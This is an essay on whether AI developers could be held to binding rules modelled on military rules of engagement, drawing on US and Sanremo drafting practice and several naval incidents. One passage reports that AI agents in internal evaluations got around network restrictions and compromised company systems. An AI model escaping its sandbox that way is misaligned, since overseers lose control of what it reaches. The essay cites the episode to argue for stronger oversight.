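# Binding conduct rules for AI developers on the model of military rules of engagement

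## What rules of engagement are, and the test they suggest for AI developers

Rules of engagement (ROE) are directives that set out when, where, how and against whom a military may use force. Armed forces issue them in advance, for disaster relief as well as war, so that a soldier at a checkpoint does not have to work out national policy and international law while a car is coming at him. Companies that build advanced AI also make risky decisions in a hurry, and in the past few years they too have come under written rules: company safety policies, pledges to governments and, more recently, laws. The question is whether any of these rules bind an AI company as rules of engagement bind an army and, if not, what is missing and whether anyone could supply it.

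The chapter *Rules of Engagement* in the US Army's handbook for military lawyers gives the joint American definition of rules of engagement (ROE), which are directives from a competent military authority that set the circumstances and limits within which US forces "will initiate and/or continue combat engagement with other forces encountered". The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) defines ROE more widely, as limits on how a force may act at all, including where it may position itself and which capabilities it may use. Four current and former officers from the British, Canadian, Australian and US forces drafted it as an unclassified guide that any country could use. Its model rules cover warning shots and the seizure of property, but also carrying weapons, computer network operations and interference with satellite communications. The wider definition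 is more useful for AI because the rules for a developer would limit what it may do with a dangerous capability, rather than when it may engage in combat.

How binding rules of engagement (ROE) are depends on the country. Cole and colleagues note that ROE are lawful commands in some nations and guidance in others. American troops receive them as a direct order from their commander, according to Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement*. In Britain, evidence of a significant breach will normally lead to an investigation by the Service Police, according to *JDP 3-46* (2018), the UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine on legal support to operations. If AI companies' rules are to be "as binding as rules of engagement", they should be held to the stricter standard of orders whose significant breaches are investigated, because almost any published policy would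 qualify as guidance.

Most soldiers know the rules from a pocket card, like the one US ground troops carried into Iraq in 2003. The card is based on a much longer and usually classified appendix to the operation order, which in turn builds on the standing rules, the baseline that applies unless a mission-specific rule changes it. Just Security cites Mark Martins, a retired general and judge advocate (a military lawyer who advises commanders), who wrote that as many as nine levels of command may add detail to the American standing rules before they reach the troops. A commander at any level may restrict the rules further for his own troops, but cannot authorise more than the level above allows.

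### Law, policy and the mission

The content of ROE comes from three places: the law of armed conflict, national policy and the needs of the particular mission.

The law of armed conflict is the international law of war, much of it in the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Rules of engagement can be stricter than this law. Some governments, for instance, allow their forces to cause less incidental harm to civilians than the law would accept. But a government cannot use them to make an unlawful use of force lawful.

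One reason armies need rules of engagement as well as law is that treaties and customary law do not translate easily into coherent operational guidance, according to Andrew Carswell, a former military lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, in *Converting treaties into tactics on military operations*. For example, the legal rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A pilot with thirty seconds to decide would struggle to apply that standard, but he can follow a cruder rule such as "No strikes on this district without the force commander's approval."

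Policy is the part of rules of engagement (ROE) that changes most visibly. The UK Ministry of Defence describes ROE as one of the key means of political control over the use of force. Forces News' *Turning the tide* reports that the British defence secretary, John Healey, changed the Royal Navy's ROE to alter how it monitors Russian warships. American rules may prohibit certain targets or weapons that the law allows, to keep a conflict from escalating or out of concern for world opinion.

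The rest of the rules come from the mission. A unit abroad for a training exercise may have authority to use force only in self-defence, which also reminds everyone that it is there to train. In Libya in 2011, a United Nations Security Council resolution set both the mission and the scope of the force that states could use.

ROE do not assign missions or prescribe tactics, such as how to clear a building. In British doctrine, the rules of engagement cover the circumstances in which offensive force is allowed, while a separate targeting directive lists the approved kinds of target and how to attack them. Together, the two documents determine who may approve an attack and how far down the chain of command that authority can be delegated. The commander chooses the tactics within those limits.

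Critics of these rules include the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, who told an assembly of generals and admirals that American forces would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement". Chris De Cock, a law professor and former senior military legal adviser to the EU, makes a more careful complaint in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024). He argues that planners have carried peacetime rules, built around "minimum force", into full-scale wars where the law does not require them, and that the mixture leaves soldiers unsure when they may shoot. He cites a checkpoint south of Basra in March 2003, where British soldiers accidentally killed their own commander when they shot dead an Iraqi who had been throwing rocks. The authorities brought no charges, because the soldiers said they had acted to defend the commander. De Cock thinks that,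 because this was a war, the test should instead have been whether the Iraqi was a lawful target.

De Cock still accepts that policy may restrain force in wartime, and would write those restraints into the operation plan. He objects to moving rules into a setting where the reasons for them no longer hold. His objection matters here because an AI company differs from an army much more than war differs from peacekeeping.

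### The AI side

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model acquires its abilities in a training run, a long computation in a data centre. Internal use comes next, when staff or other AI systems use the model inside the company. Release means giving customers or the public access to the model. During this process the developer runs capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do particular dangerous things, such as breaking into a computer network.

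Events in 2026 suggest that AI developers need rules for internal training and testing, not only for release. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises this account, which comes from a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. OpenAI's engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp what it meant until an audit in July.

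The main written rules at the companies are their safety frameworks, published documents that describe how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models. A framework typically names capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards, and attaches if-then commitments to them. If a model reaches a threshold, a stated safeguard or a pause follows. One advantage, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), is that people who disagree about whether the danger is close can still agree on what should happen if it arrives. It adds that developers can adopt such commitments voluntarily and that regulators could potentially enforce them.

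The 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, found that most risk management at frontier labs remains voluntary, although California and the EU now require developers to publish their frameworks. In September 2026 six companies signed commitments at the White House, and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the commitments as part of a self-regulatory approach. "Morally binding" is an odd phrase, and it leaves open what would make such commitments legally binding.

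Nobody seems to have proposed rules of engagement for AI developers under that name. In writing about AI, the phrase tends to refer to rules for armies that use AI. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025), for example, calls for rules of engagement for generative AI in the military and notes that none has yet appeared.

Related ideas exist under other names. An open letter covered in eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* calls for binding international limits on AI. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) considers how specific the legal requirements for each of nine safety practices should be, and who should specify them.

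The closest existing work is *Who Can Say No?*, in which Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who inside an organisation can stop a system, who answers for letting it go ahead, who outside checks the decision, and what happens once AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. They accept an answer only if it contains a named person, a date, a number, and either a stop that someone has used or tested or an admission that there has been none. They also separate rules for the machine from rules for people. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, for instance, forbids its models to resist shutdown but doesn't specify who can shut them down or who must answer for not doing so. Rules of engagement for developers would be rules for people, binding the company and its staff whatever the model's own instructions may be.

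### The six questions

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes governing to include setting rules, enforcing them, settling disputes about how they apply, and holding people to account for disobedience. Rules of engagement do most of this fairly concretely, and six questions identify how. The questions test whether a rule binds, not whether it is good, so an army's rules could pass all six and still permit far too much killing.

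1. Who issues the rule, and is it someone other than those it binds? A company that writes its own rule can drop it when it becomes expensive. The US secretary of defense approves the American standing rules, and a battalion that dislikes them cannot repeal them. The separation is not perfect even here, since commanders help to draft the rules and the state that issues them is the state doing the fighting.

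2. Which triggers and which actions does the rule fix in advance? People decide worse once money or fear is involved. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading at a price level they chose while everyone was calm. In ROE a typical trigger is hostile intent, the threat of imminent use of force, and the action it permits is self-defence. Some judgement always survives: under the American rules "imminent" need not mean immediate.

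3. What does silence mean? No drafter foresees everything, and a new AI model may well have abilities that nobody wrote a rule about. Under the Sanremo approach, commanders must assume that they have no authority for an action the rules do not mention, apart from self-defence. The American default is nearly the opposite. Commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic unless a supplemental measure, a rule added for the mission, restricts it, though some weapons and tactics need approval from the top. The same page of rules could therefore permit very different things in two armies.

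4. Who may grant an exception or change the rule, and how do they record it? If exceptions are easy and leave no trace, the rule is optional. ROE handle this partly through retained rules, which a commander may use only after a named higher authority approves. The approval can come by the quickest means available, with formal confirmation afterwards. In the US system, even a subordinate who makes the secretary's rules stricter has to notify the secretary.

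5. Who checks compliance, and with what access? A rule that nobody can see broken restrains only people who were going to keep it anyway. British forces must keep an operational record of their decisions and of the basis for each, and a court may later obtain it. Outsiders have much less to go on, because the rules for real operations are generally classified. Checks can also weaken while the rules stay as they were. Human Rights Watch, in *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), objected that Hegseth had replaced the top judge advocates of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams whose job was to limit harm to civilians.

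6. What follows a breach? If the answer is nothing, or a revised policy document, then the rule was advice. A British soldier who breaks the rules can face a police investigation and, if the act was also a crime, a court martial. An AI company's equivalent might be a fine, a lost contract or an order to switch the model off, but somebody has to have the power to impose it.

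## How the rules are drafted: the US standing rules and the Sanremo Handbook

American rules of engagement start from a standing document that commanders adjust for each mission. Drafters using Cole and colleagues' *Sanremo Handbook* instead assemble a new set of rules for each mission from a numbered menu. The difference matters most in situations the drafters did not foresee.

### From the Secretary of Defense to the gun crew

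The Secretary of Defense approves the American standing rules, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, issues them as instruction CJCSI 3121.01B. The present version, which covers computer networks and satellites, dates from June 2005 and was still current in January 2026. After a freedom-of-information request, the Department of Defense (2023) released a copy but withheld most of the supplemental measures, so outsiders can read how the system works but little of what it permits.

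Each supplemental measure has a number that indicates who may approve it. Some require approval from the Secretary and others from a combatant commander, the officer in charge of all US forces in a region such as the Middle East. According to *Rules of Engagement*, the chapter in the US Army's handbook for military lawyers, these measures generally permit something that would otherwise be prohibited. The measures that more junior commanders may approve impose restrictions instead.

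| Number of the measure | Who may approve it | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| 001–099 | The President or the Secretary of Defense | Permits a weapon, tactic or operation |
| 100–199 | A combatant commander, unless the Secretary withholds the power | Permits a weapon, tactic or operation |
| 200 and above | More junior commanders, unless a superior withholds the power | Restricts a weapon, tactic or operation |

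A planning cell can draft the rules. The head of operations is responsible for the drafting, with a judge advocate as his principal assistant. The cell reviews the rules already in force and the political limits on the mission, then tests each possible plan in a wargame. If a plan requires a junior commander to make a decision normally reserved for a higher headquarters, the cell notes that he will need that authority. Once the commander has chosen a plan, the cell drafts a request for any missing authority.

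In coalitions, more people review the draft rules. A procedure for multinational task forces, also titled *Rules of Engagement*, puts intelligence, operations, planning and legal staff in the cell. Specialists revise their first list, the heads of operations and planning review it, and the legal officer briefs the deputy commander and then the commander. If the draft changes, it goes back to the land, sea and air components for comment. This is slow, but the people who will work under the rules see them before they take effect.

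The Army chapter traces one rule down the chain of command. Unobserved indirect fire is artillery or mortar fire that lands where no observer can see it and correct the aim. Suppose neither the Secretary nor the combatant commander has restricted it. The commander of a joint task force, which combines several services for one operation, adds a restriction for his own troops and sends it out with the rules he received from above. A brigade commander under him could ban such fire entirely but could not lift the restriction. On a gun crew's pocket card, the result might be one line, "Do not fire unless an observer can see the target area."

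A task force commander who tightens the rules must notify the Secretary. Rules that forbid too much can get the commander's own soldiers killed or make the mission impossible, and the Secretary presumably wants to know before that happens. Martins (2001), in *Deadly Force Is Authorized, but Also Trained*, reports a warning from Hays Parks, a retired Marine colonel, that restrictive and unsuitable rules were endangering American forces. Some senior commanders bar their subordinates from changing the rules at all.

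An AI company has less reason to worry about this, because if a manager tightened a safety rule, the usual result would be lost time or money rather than lost lives. The company could probably do without the requirement to notify top leadership, but it would still need the ban on loosening rules.

A commander at any level may send a request up the chain for a supplemental measure, and the Army chapter gives practical advice on how to get one. Officials at higher headquarters believe they have already chosen suitable rules, so the request has to explain why those rules don't suit this case, perhaps because the unit has a mission that nobody foresaw. Requests for measures that need the Secretary's approval should be rare, because those measures have already had a lot of thought. Any headquarters along the way can refuse a request, and sometimes a lawyer higher up replies that the unit already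 has the authority it is asking for.

The instruction the Department of Defense released includes sample messages. In one, a task force asks its combatant commander for measure 110 so it can use riot control agents, "to include cayenne pepper spray", to protect its people and buildings in a high-crime area. Two other messages concern a border conflict between two allies, in which US forces must stay neutral and keep 50 nautical miles from both coasts. When the fighting dies down, the second message cancels the distance limit and orders the force to watch a third country that may try to restart the conflict.

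Each unit numbers its requests and its approvals in sequence, and each approval cites the request it answers. Anyone with access to the file can therefore work out who asked for an authority, who granted it and when. Few people have that access. A measure's number and its meaning are each unclassified, but a message that puts the two together is confidential.

### The Sanremo menu

The handbook by Cole and colleagues is now available in the six official languages of the United Nations, as well as Bosnian, Hungarian and Thai. The later *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* is also a guide to drafting national and multinational rules.

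The core of the Sanremo method is a long menu of model rules. Each activity has a numbered series, such as 23 for warning shots or 131 for computer network operations, and each series contains lettered options. Option A is often a flat prohibition, followed by permissions. Drafters choose only the rules they need for the mission.

In every set of rules, the drafters must include a choice on self-defence by individuals and by units, protecting other people, warnings and carrying weapons, even if the choice is to prohibit the activity. A mission that goes beyond self-defence also needs a rule on using force to accomplish it, and an armed conflict needs rules on targets and neutrals. The drafters then go through the options that usually matter on land, at sea or in the air, and finally check the whole menu for anything they missed.

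Many of the model rules contain the word "SPECIFY", which marks a blank. Series 24 covers disabling fire, meaning shots that stop a ship or vehicle from manoeuvring without destroying it. Rule 24 A prohibits disabling fire and rule 24 C permits it without conditions. Rule 24 B lies between them:

> Use of disabling fire to compel compliance with (SPECIFY instructions) is permitted.

The handbook's worked example is Operation Restore Stability, a naval force that enforces United Nations sanctions on an imaginary country called Alpha. Its drafters fill the blank with the Security Council resolution (UNSCR) that imposed the sanctions:

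> Use of disabling fire to compel compliance with UNSCR XXXX is permitted.

They then add a line that retains the rule for the commander of the operation, so a ship's captain needs the commander's approval before using it. The commander may approve a single use or give permission for a period, an area or a whole mission.

Other rules in the same order need no approval, or approval from someone more senior. A captain may fire warning shots on his own authority. Boarding a ship without agreement needs approval from the commander of the whole multinational force, who ranks above the commander of the operation. The drafters have decided in advance who must approve each action, so the captain does not have to guess which ones are serious enough to refer upwards.

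Some rules have several blanks. Rule 131 B, on attacking computer networks, requires the drafter to fill in who authorises the attack, what effect it may have, what kind of system it may hit and whose system that is. The rule is only a template until someone fills in all four. A company policy that promises "appropriate safeguards" also has a blank, because somebody still has to specify the safeguards.

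Before seeking approval, the drafters compare the rules with the mission's tasks. If the force has to do something the rules do not permit, the drafters revise the rules.

### Asking for more, and being refused

Under the Sanremo method, a commander who finds the rules unclear or unsuitable must immediately ask for a change or clarification. He sends a request message explaining why he needs the new rule and what will happen if he does not get it. His superior grants or refuses the request in an authorisation message. An implementation message then puts the authorised rules into effect among the troops. The commander who sends it can add restrictions or withhold some of the rules he was authorised to use.

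All three types of message have the same five paragraphs: the reasons, the new rules, the rules cancelled, the rules still in force and any remarks. Each message repeats the complete list of current rules, so a commander can throw away all but the latest one. This removes the common excuse of having worked from old amendments that didn't quite fit together.

In the worked example, warships from a country called Bravo harass the sanctions force, and smugglers operate in Bravo's territorial sea. The operation's commander asks for two new rules. Rule 20 D would let him use force, including deadly force, against anyone using force to interfere with the mission. Rule 50 F, which the drafters wrote themselves under a spare number, would let his ships enter Bravo's waters to disrupt the smuggling. His superior grants 20 D but refuses 50 F for now, because the UN Secretary-General is engaged in diplomacy.

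The commander had a sound military reason for entering Bravo's waters, but his request was refused for a political reason that he may not have known about. The implementation message then passes both the refusal and the reason for it to the whole task force, so no captain can assume that permission is coming.

The first paragraph of the sample authorisation mistakenly grants "Rule 20C", which the force already had. But the format requires the full text of every rule, and the new rule appears in the next paragraph under its correct number, 20 D, so a reader can see at once what the superior meant.

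The example also has a more serious flaw. Rule 20 C permits deadly force to accomplish the mission, and under the Sanremo method permission to use deadly force includes every lesser degree of force that the law allows. A captain could argue that 20 C lets him use disabling fire without asking permission, although the drafters reserved rule 24 B, which covers disabling fire, for the commander of the operation. Presumably the more specific rule takes precedence, but the sample order does not settle this. A broader rule in the same order can make a rule pointless even if its blanks are filled in correctly.

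Multinational forces face a further difficulty because each government approves the rules for its own troops. The handbook suggests a table of what each nation may do, so that the force commander knows which ship to send even though the rules still differ. In its sample of four countries, two cannot use disabling fire at all, one can use it only with permission from higher authority, and only one can board a ship.

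### What silence means

Rules of engagement can be clear but cannot cover every situation, although Margaret Thatcher wrote in her memoirs that they "have to be clear and cover all potential eventualities". Cole and colleagues concede that their menu cannot anticipate every mission, so they include spare numbers for additional rules. The default has to cover whatever the rules still leave out.

The permissive American default and the restrictive Sanremo one lead to opposite results for unobserved indirect fire. If the American rules for a mission do not mention it, a commander on the spot may use it. Under a set of Sanremo rules, he may use it only if the set includes rule 27 B, which permits it.

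Both defaults have exceptions. The Sanremo Handbook exempts some ordinary activities. Soldiers may fire at a target they can see, and artillery may fire where an observer can watch the impact, unless a rule restricts them. Ships and aircraft keep their usual rights of navigation and overflight. Under the US rules, commanders need explicit permission to use the weapons and tactics that the Secretary and the combatant commanders reserve for themselves.

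The American default also reverses inside the United States. The same 2005 instruction contains separate rules for the use of force there, which cover help to civil authorities and the defence of US territory on land. Any weapon or tactic not approved in these rules requires the Secretary's permission. The same soldiers may operate under both sets of rules, and the Secretary approves both.

The most likely explanation is that the more dangerous mistake is different in each place. In a battle abroad, hesitation may be fatal, and the instruction calls for rules and training that prevent "any hesitation" over whether and how to use force. Among American civilians, the greater danger is probably a soldier who uses a weapon without approval.

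AI developers face the same choice over a model's unexpected abilities. Under a permissive default, staff may keep using and selling the model until someone imposes a restriction, while under a restrictive default they must stop until someone with the authority approves. The restrictive default seems right where the harm could be severe and the main drawback of waiting is delay, but applying it to everything would stop a company's work over trivial surprises. Developers could avoid this by following the pattern of the Sanremo exceptions, leaving routine work free and requiring explicit permission for a short list of dangerous activities and anything that resembles them.

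### Writing for people under stress

The Army chapter's advice to drafters is mostly about what to leave out. Strategy and doctrine belong in the commander's orders, as do tactics, because a rule that prescribes how to fight reduces flexibility. Safety steps for handling a weapon belong in the unit's standing procedures. The rules should not repeat the law of armed conflict at length, although a commander may stress one part that matters for the mission, as the rules for the 1991 Gulf War did with cultural property. The rules should be short enough to remember and free of heavy qualification.

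The pocket card is the shortest version of the rules. The chapter recommends short imperative sentences in common words, with one idea each, and adds that rules of engagement "are not an exercise in lawyering". A card should focus on what is specific to the mission, such as which forces are hostile, what property soldiers may protect with deadly force and whom they may detain. If the rules change, the unit can print the new card in a different colour and destroy the old ones, or put a date on every card.

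Even good cards need some qualifications. The Sanremo model card for self-defence tells a soldier to shout a warning before he fires, "if time and circumstances permit". Without those words the rule would be clearer, but a soldier might be killed while giving the warning. The Army chapter accepts that such conditions are often necessary and advises putting them in separate sentences.

Soldiers also cannot read a card while under attack, so units train on the rules with role players. In one exercise from the Army chapter, someone tries to steal packaged meals. The soldier may use force to stop him, but not deadly force, since the meals are not essential to the mission. If the thief then threatens to kill the soldier, deadly force becomes lawful in self-defence. A soldier who has practised this once is more likely to apply the rules correctly than one who has only read them.

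In practice, staffs often neglect the drafting. Ian Kippen, a retired British Army officer, describes his frustrations as a NATO planner in a 2021 article also called *Rules of Engagement*. While reviewing the plan for one exercise, he found that someone had copied its annex on rules of engagement from the previous exercise, which had a completely different scenario. A ready-made menu probably makes this easier, because a copied annex looks just as professional as an original one. The Sanremo checklist requires staff to compare each rule with the mission's tasks, which should expose the copying if they make the comparison.

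Kippen also complains that operations staff leave all the drafting to the legal adviser. Few lawyers are also experts in artillery or special operations, so legal advisers end up writing rules for activities they don't understand. The official guidance is a little inconsistent on this. The Army chapter says that a judge advocate cannot draft the rules alone and that commanders are ultimately responsible for them. The coalition procedure also calls the drafting a shared responsibility, but it tells the legal officer to be ready to "lead the way", which a busy operations officer may take as permission to stay out of it.

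Kippen would work from the bottom up, with planners listing the actions that troops must take to achieve each objective and writing beside each action the rule that authorises it. Political leaders could then see what they were approving, and a government that wanted to strike out a rule would know which part of the plan it was disabling. Kippen admits that plans hardly ever link actions to rules in this way. The two normally go in separate annexes.

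## How the rules are interpreted: Beirut, the USS Stark and the USS Vincennes

Even when a rule is well drafted, a soldier has to decide whether it applies to the situation in front of him. In self-defence, this usually means deciding whether somebody else is about to attack. In the 1980s, American forces made serious mistakes both by failing to recognise real threats and by seeing threats where there were none. Official investigators reconstructed two of these mistakes almost minute by minute.

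### Hostile act and hostile intent

American forces may defend themselves against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The Army chapter *Rules of Engagement* defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property designated for protection. The definition also includes force that directly impedes the mission. A hostile act is fairly easy to recognise because the attack has already begun.

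Hostile intent is harder to judge because it is the threat of an imminent use of force. American troops at any level may decide whether force is imminent, using all the facts they know at the time. Cole and colleagues ask for a reasonable belief that an attack is coming. A commander can therefore be completely wrong about the facts and still comply with the rule.

Cole and colleagues divide hostile intent into capability and intention. Staff can often look up capability in advance, such as the range of an aircraft's missiles. They have to infer intention from behaviour, and the handbook gives these possible indicators:

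- aiming weapons
- moving in the way an attacker would
- coming close enough to release a weapon
- pointing a targeting radar or laser at the force
- passing information about targets to others
- laying naval mines, or preparing to
- ignoring attempts to find out what the person or vessel intends

According to the handbook, no checklist can establish the other side's intentions. If there is time, a commander should test them, for example with a radio call, a warning shot or a change of course to see whether the other side follows. These tests work only if an innocent person would notice them and know how to respond.

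Once an American authority has declared a force hostile, troops may attack its members without waiting for threatening behaviour, unless those members are surrendering or out of action through wounds or sickness. The difficulty then is identifying the enemy correctly.

### Beirut, 1983

On 23 October 1983 a truck circled a car park outside the US Marine compound at Beirut airport, sped up and crashed through the wire. It drove into the headquarters building and exploded. The DOD Commission on Beirut International Airport Terrorist Act counted 241 American military personnel killed.

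*Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* (Martins, 1994) reports that one sentry watched the truck and then crouched in his post, while another loaded his rifle but did not fire. Both had started their watch without a magazine in their rifles, although the cards in their pockets required one.

The Marines had been working under two sets of rules since May, one on a blue card and one on a white card. In its *Conclusions and Recommendations*, the commission found that the mission statement, the original rules and the two cards "contributed to a mind-set that detracted from the readiness" of the force. It also found that the Marine commander had no single set of rules with specific guidance on vehicle bombs, although a vehicle bomb had destroyed the US embassy in April. The rules were one of several causes, and it is unclear whether a sentry who fired at once could have stopped the truck.

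### The USS Stark, 1987

In 1987 Iraq and Iran were at war, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. Before the frigate USS Stark joined the American force there, a briefer told its officers that a deliberate attack on a US warship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate attack was a significant danger.

The U.S. Navy (2018) has released Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation of what followed, with its opinions and recommendations blacked out. The investigation quotes the rules in force, under which a captain had the right and the responsibility to take all possible measures to protect his ship, including against an imminent attack. He was supposed to ask an unidentified aircraft for its identity and intentions, warn it if it kept coming, and then take stronger steps. The rules also included the statement, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

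On the evening of 17 May an American radar plane was tracking an Iraqi fighter as it flew south. The Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, told the officer in charge of the operations room to keep a close eye on it, and later went to his cabin. The timeline from there is short:

- **9:03 pm:** The fighter is 43 nautical miles away. A radar operator asks to send it a standard warning, and the officer in charge replies, "No, wait."
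- **9:05:** The fighter turns towards the ship. Nobody in the operations room notices.
- **9:07:** The fighter launches an Exocet missile. At about the same time the officer notices the turn, sends for the captain and orders a warning.
- **9:08:** The Stark sends its first warning, in the wrong words. The fighter launches a second missile.
- **9:09:** Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart.

The attack killed 37 sailors. The Stark never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure. Its crew had assumed the fighter would pass by and organised themselves to collect data for the report they would have to send afterwards. The operator of the ship's automatic close-range gun had gone to the toilet about twenty minutes before the missiles hit, and the gun was on standby.

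According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, Sharp concluded that the ship's weapons, properly used, could have defended it before it was hit. The rules had allowed the Stark to act, but its officers did not recognise the danger in time. OpenAI's engineers made a similar mistake in May 2026 over their AI agents' unauthorised traffic.

Unnamed officials said Sharp wanted Brindel court-martialed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed*. The Navy instead reprimanded Brindel and the ship's weapons officer, and both left the service, the newspaper reported in *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*.

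### The USS Vincennes, 1988

After the attack on the Stark, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later wrote that the revision clarified their authority to act against hostile intent. They did not have to wait to be shot at, and they had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their units. The earlier rules had already allowed Brindel to fire first, so the revision seems to have changed the emphasis more than the commanders' authority, though much of the text is still secret.

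The rules changed again in April 1988. Cox (2018) reports in *The Fog of War* that President Reagan authorised US Navy ships to engage Iranian warships while they were attacking neutral merchant ships. Before then, American captains could manoeuvre aggressively to deter such attacks, but could fire only in self-defence or if they saw hostile intent towards a US Navy ship.

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, after one of them had fired at the ship's helicopter. During the fight, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from an airfield at Bandar Abbas that the Iranian military also used. Seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing about 290 people.

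The Vincennes's computers recorded what its radar detected and which buttons its crew pressed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could therefore compare the crew's reports with that data.

| | What the crew reported | What the ship's systems recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | Only the airliner's assigned code, of a type that civilian aircraft use |
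| Altitude | About 7,800 feet and descending | Climbing throughout, and at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 383 knots |
| Path | Off its route and moving into an attack position | Inside its air corridor, about 3 nautical miles from the centre line |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. An operator had selected the airliner on his console as it took off, but the equipment that read identification signals stayed pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried a signal to the ship from a military aircraft on the ground.

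The altitude reports are harder to explain. One crew member's memory of 7,800 feet matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, while it was falling. But another operator had reported a descent before the captain fired, when his display should have shown a climb. The investigators thought he might have confused the range with the altitude. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously changes the evidence to fit what he expects. The operator already believed the aircraft was an F-14 coming to attack.

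The captain, Will Rogers, relied on an air-warfare adviser, who repeated the report of a descent without checking the display in front of him. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time. Even so, he held fire until the aircraft was about 10 miles away, although his superior had agreed that he could engage at 20 nautical miles after a warning.

The attempts to test the aircraft's intentions were of little use, because an innocent pilot and an attacker could both have failed to respond. The airline pilot was busy with take-off and air traffic control, and was probably not listening to the emergency frequency. The warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. The Vincennes also pointed its fire-control radar at the airliner, but civilian aircraft do not normally carry equipment to detect this.

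Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found that Rogers had acted within the rules, given the information his crew gave him. The released report omits most of those rules, so outsiders cannot check this finding. Fogarty also thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data.

His superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it was decisive, stressing that the aircraft had left an airfield with military traffic, was heading towards the ship during a battle and had not answered warnings. But an ordinary airliner flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai that morning could also have fitted this description. If Crowe was right, the crew might have shot down the airliner even if they had reported its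 altitude correctly, and the fault would lie more with the standard than with the crew.

Fogarty recommended no discipline. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser for failing to check his information, but Crowe recommended withdrawing it, and the Secretary of Defense agreed.

### Opposite errors under the same kind of standard

Brindel and Rogers both had to decide whether an approaching aircraft posed an imminent threat. The Stark's officers assumed that an attacking aircraft was harmless, and the Vincennes's crew made the opposite mistake. Fogarty listed the Stark among the considerations behind Rogers's decision, so the response to the first error may have contributed to the second.

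Telling captains to fire sooner reduces the risk of missing an attack but increases the risk of killing innocent people, and telling them to wait does the reverse. Better information can reduce both risks, and some of the recommendations after the Vincennes incident aimed to provide it. Crowe wanted engineers to look at having the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so that a captain would not have to rely on someone shouting it across a noisy room.

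The punishments also encouraged captains to fire. Two of the Stark's officers lost their careers, while the Navy disciplined nobody on the Vincennes. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the Stark's officers had also left their ship badly unprepared. Still, a captain who knew about both cases could reasonably conclude that hesitating was more dangerous for him than firing.

The problem arose again in July 2012, when sailors on a US Navy supply vessel off Dubai fired on a small boat approaching at high speed, killing an Indian fisherman and wounding three other people. Investigators found that the sailors had followed the rules, according to the Star-Advertiser's *U.S. Navy clears sailors in deadly Dubai shooting* (2013). The article notes that crews were on guard because of earlier boat attacks, including the 2000 bombing of the USS Cole, which killed 17 sailors.

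AI developers face a similar choice when they decide how much evidence of a dangerous ability should stop work on a model. A lower threshold catches more real dangers but causes more false alarms. Stopping work on a model rarely kills anyone, so a developer can set a lower threshold than a ship's captain can. The Vincennes case also suggests that whoever makes the decision should see the test results directly, because a manager who hears only that a model "looks fine" is relying on other people's reading of the data, much as Rogers did.

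### The Black Hawks and practical drift

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone against Iraqi aircraft. Their pilots flew past the helicopters to identify them but mistook them for Iraqi Hinds, a Soviet-designed helicopter. The crew of an American radar plane responsible for controlling aircraft in the area did not stop the attack.

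Scott Snook, a US Army officer, studied the case in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). He argued that the main cause was "practical drift", in which daily practice gradually moves away from the written rules. Planners write strict rules with the worst case in mind. On ordinary days the rules seem excessive, so each group finds shortcuts that suit its own work. When nothing goes wrong, the shortcuts become normal. But each group still assumes the others are following the written rules.

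One written order prohibited other aircraft from entering the zone until fighters had checked it. The helicopter crews had got into the habit of entering earlier because their work required it. They were also using the identification code for flights outside the zone, apparently unaware that a different one applied inside. The fighter pilots expected to arrive first and did not know that the helicopters were there. Neither habit had caused a disaster before, but that morning both contributed to one, along with the pilots' misidentification and the radar crew's silence.

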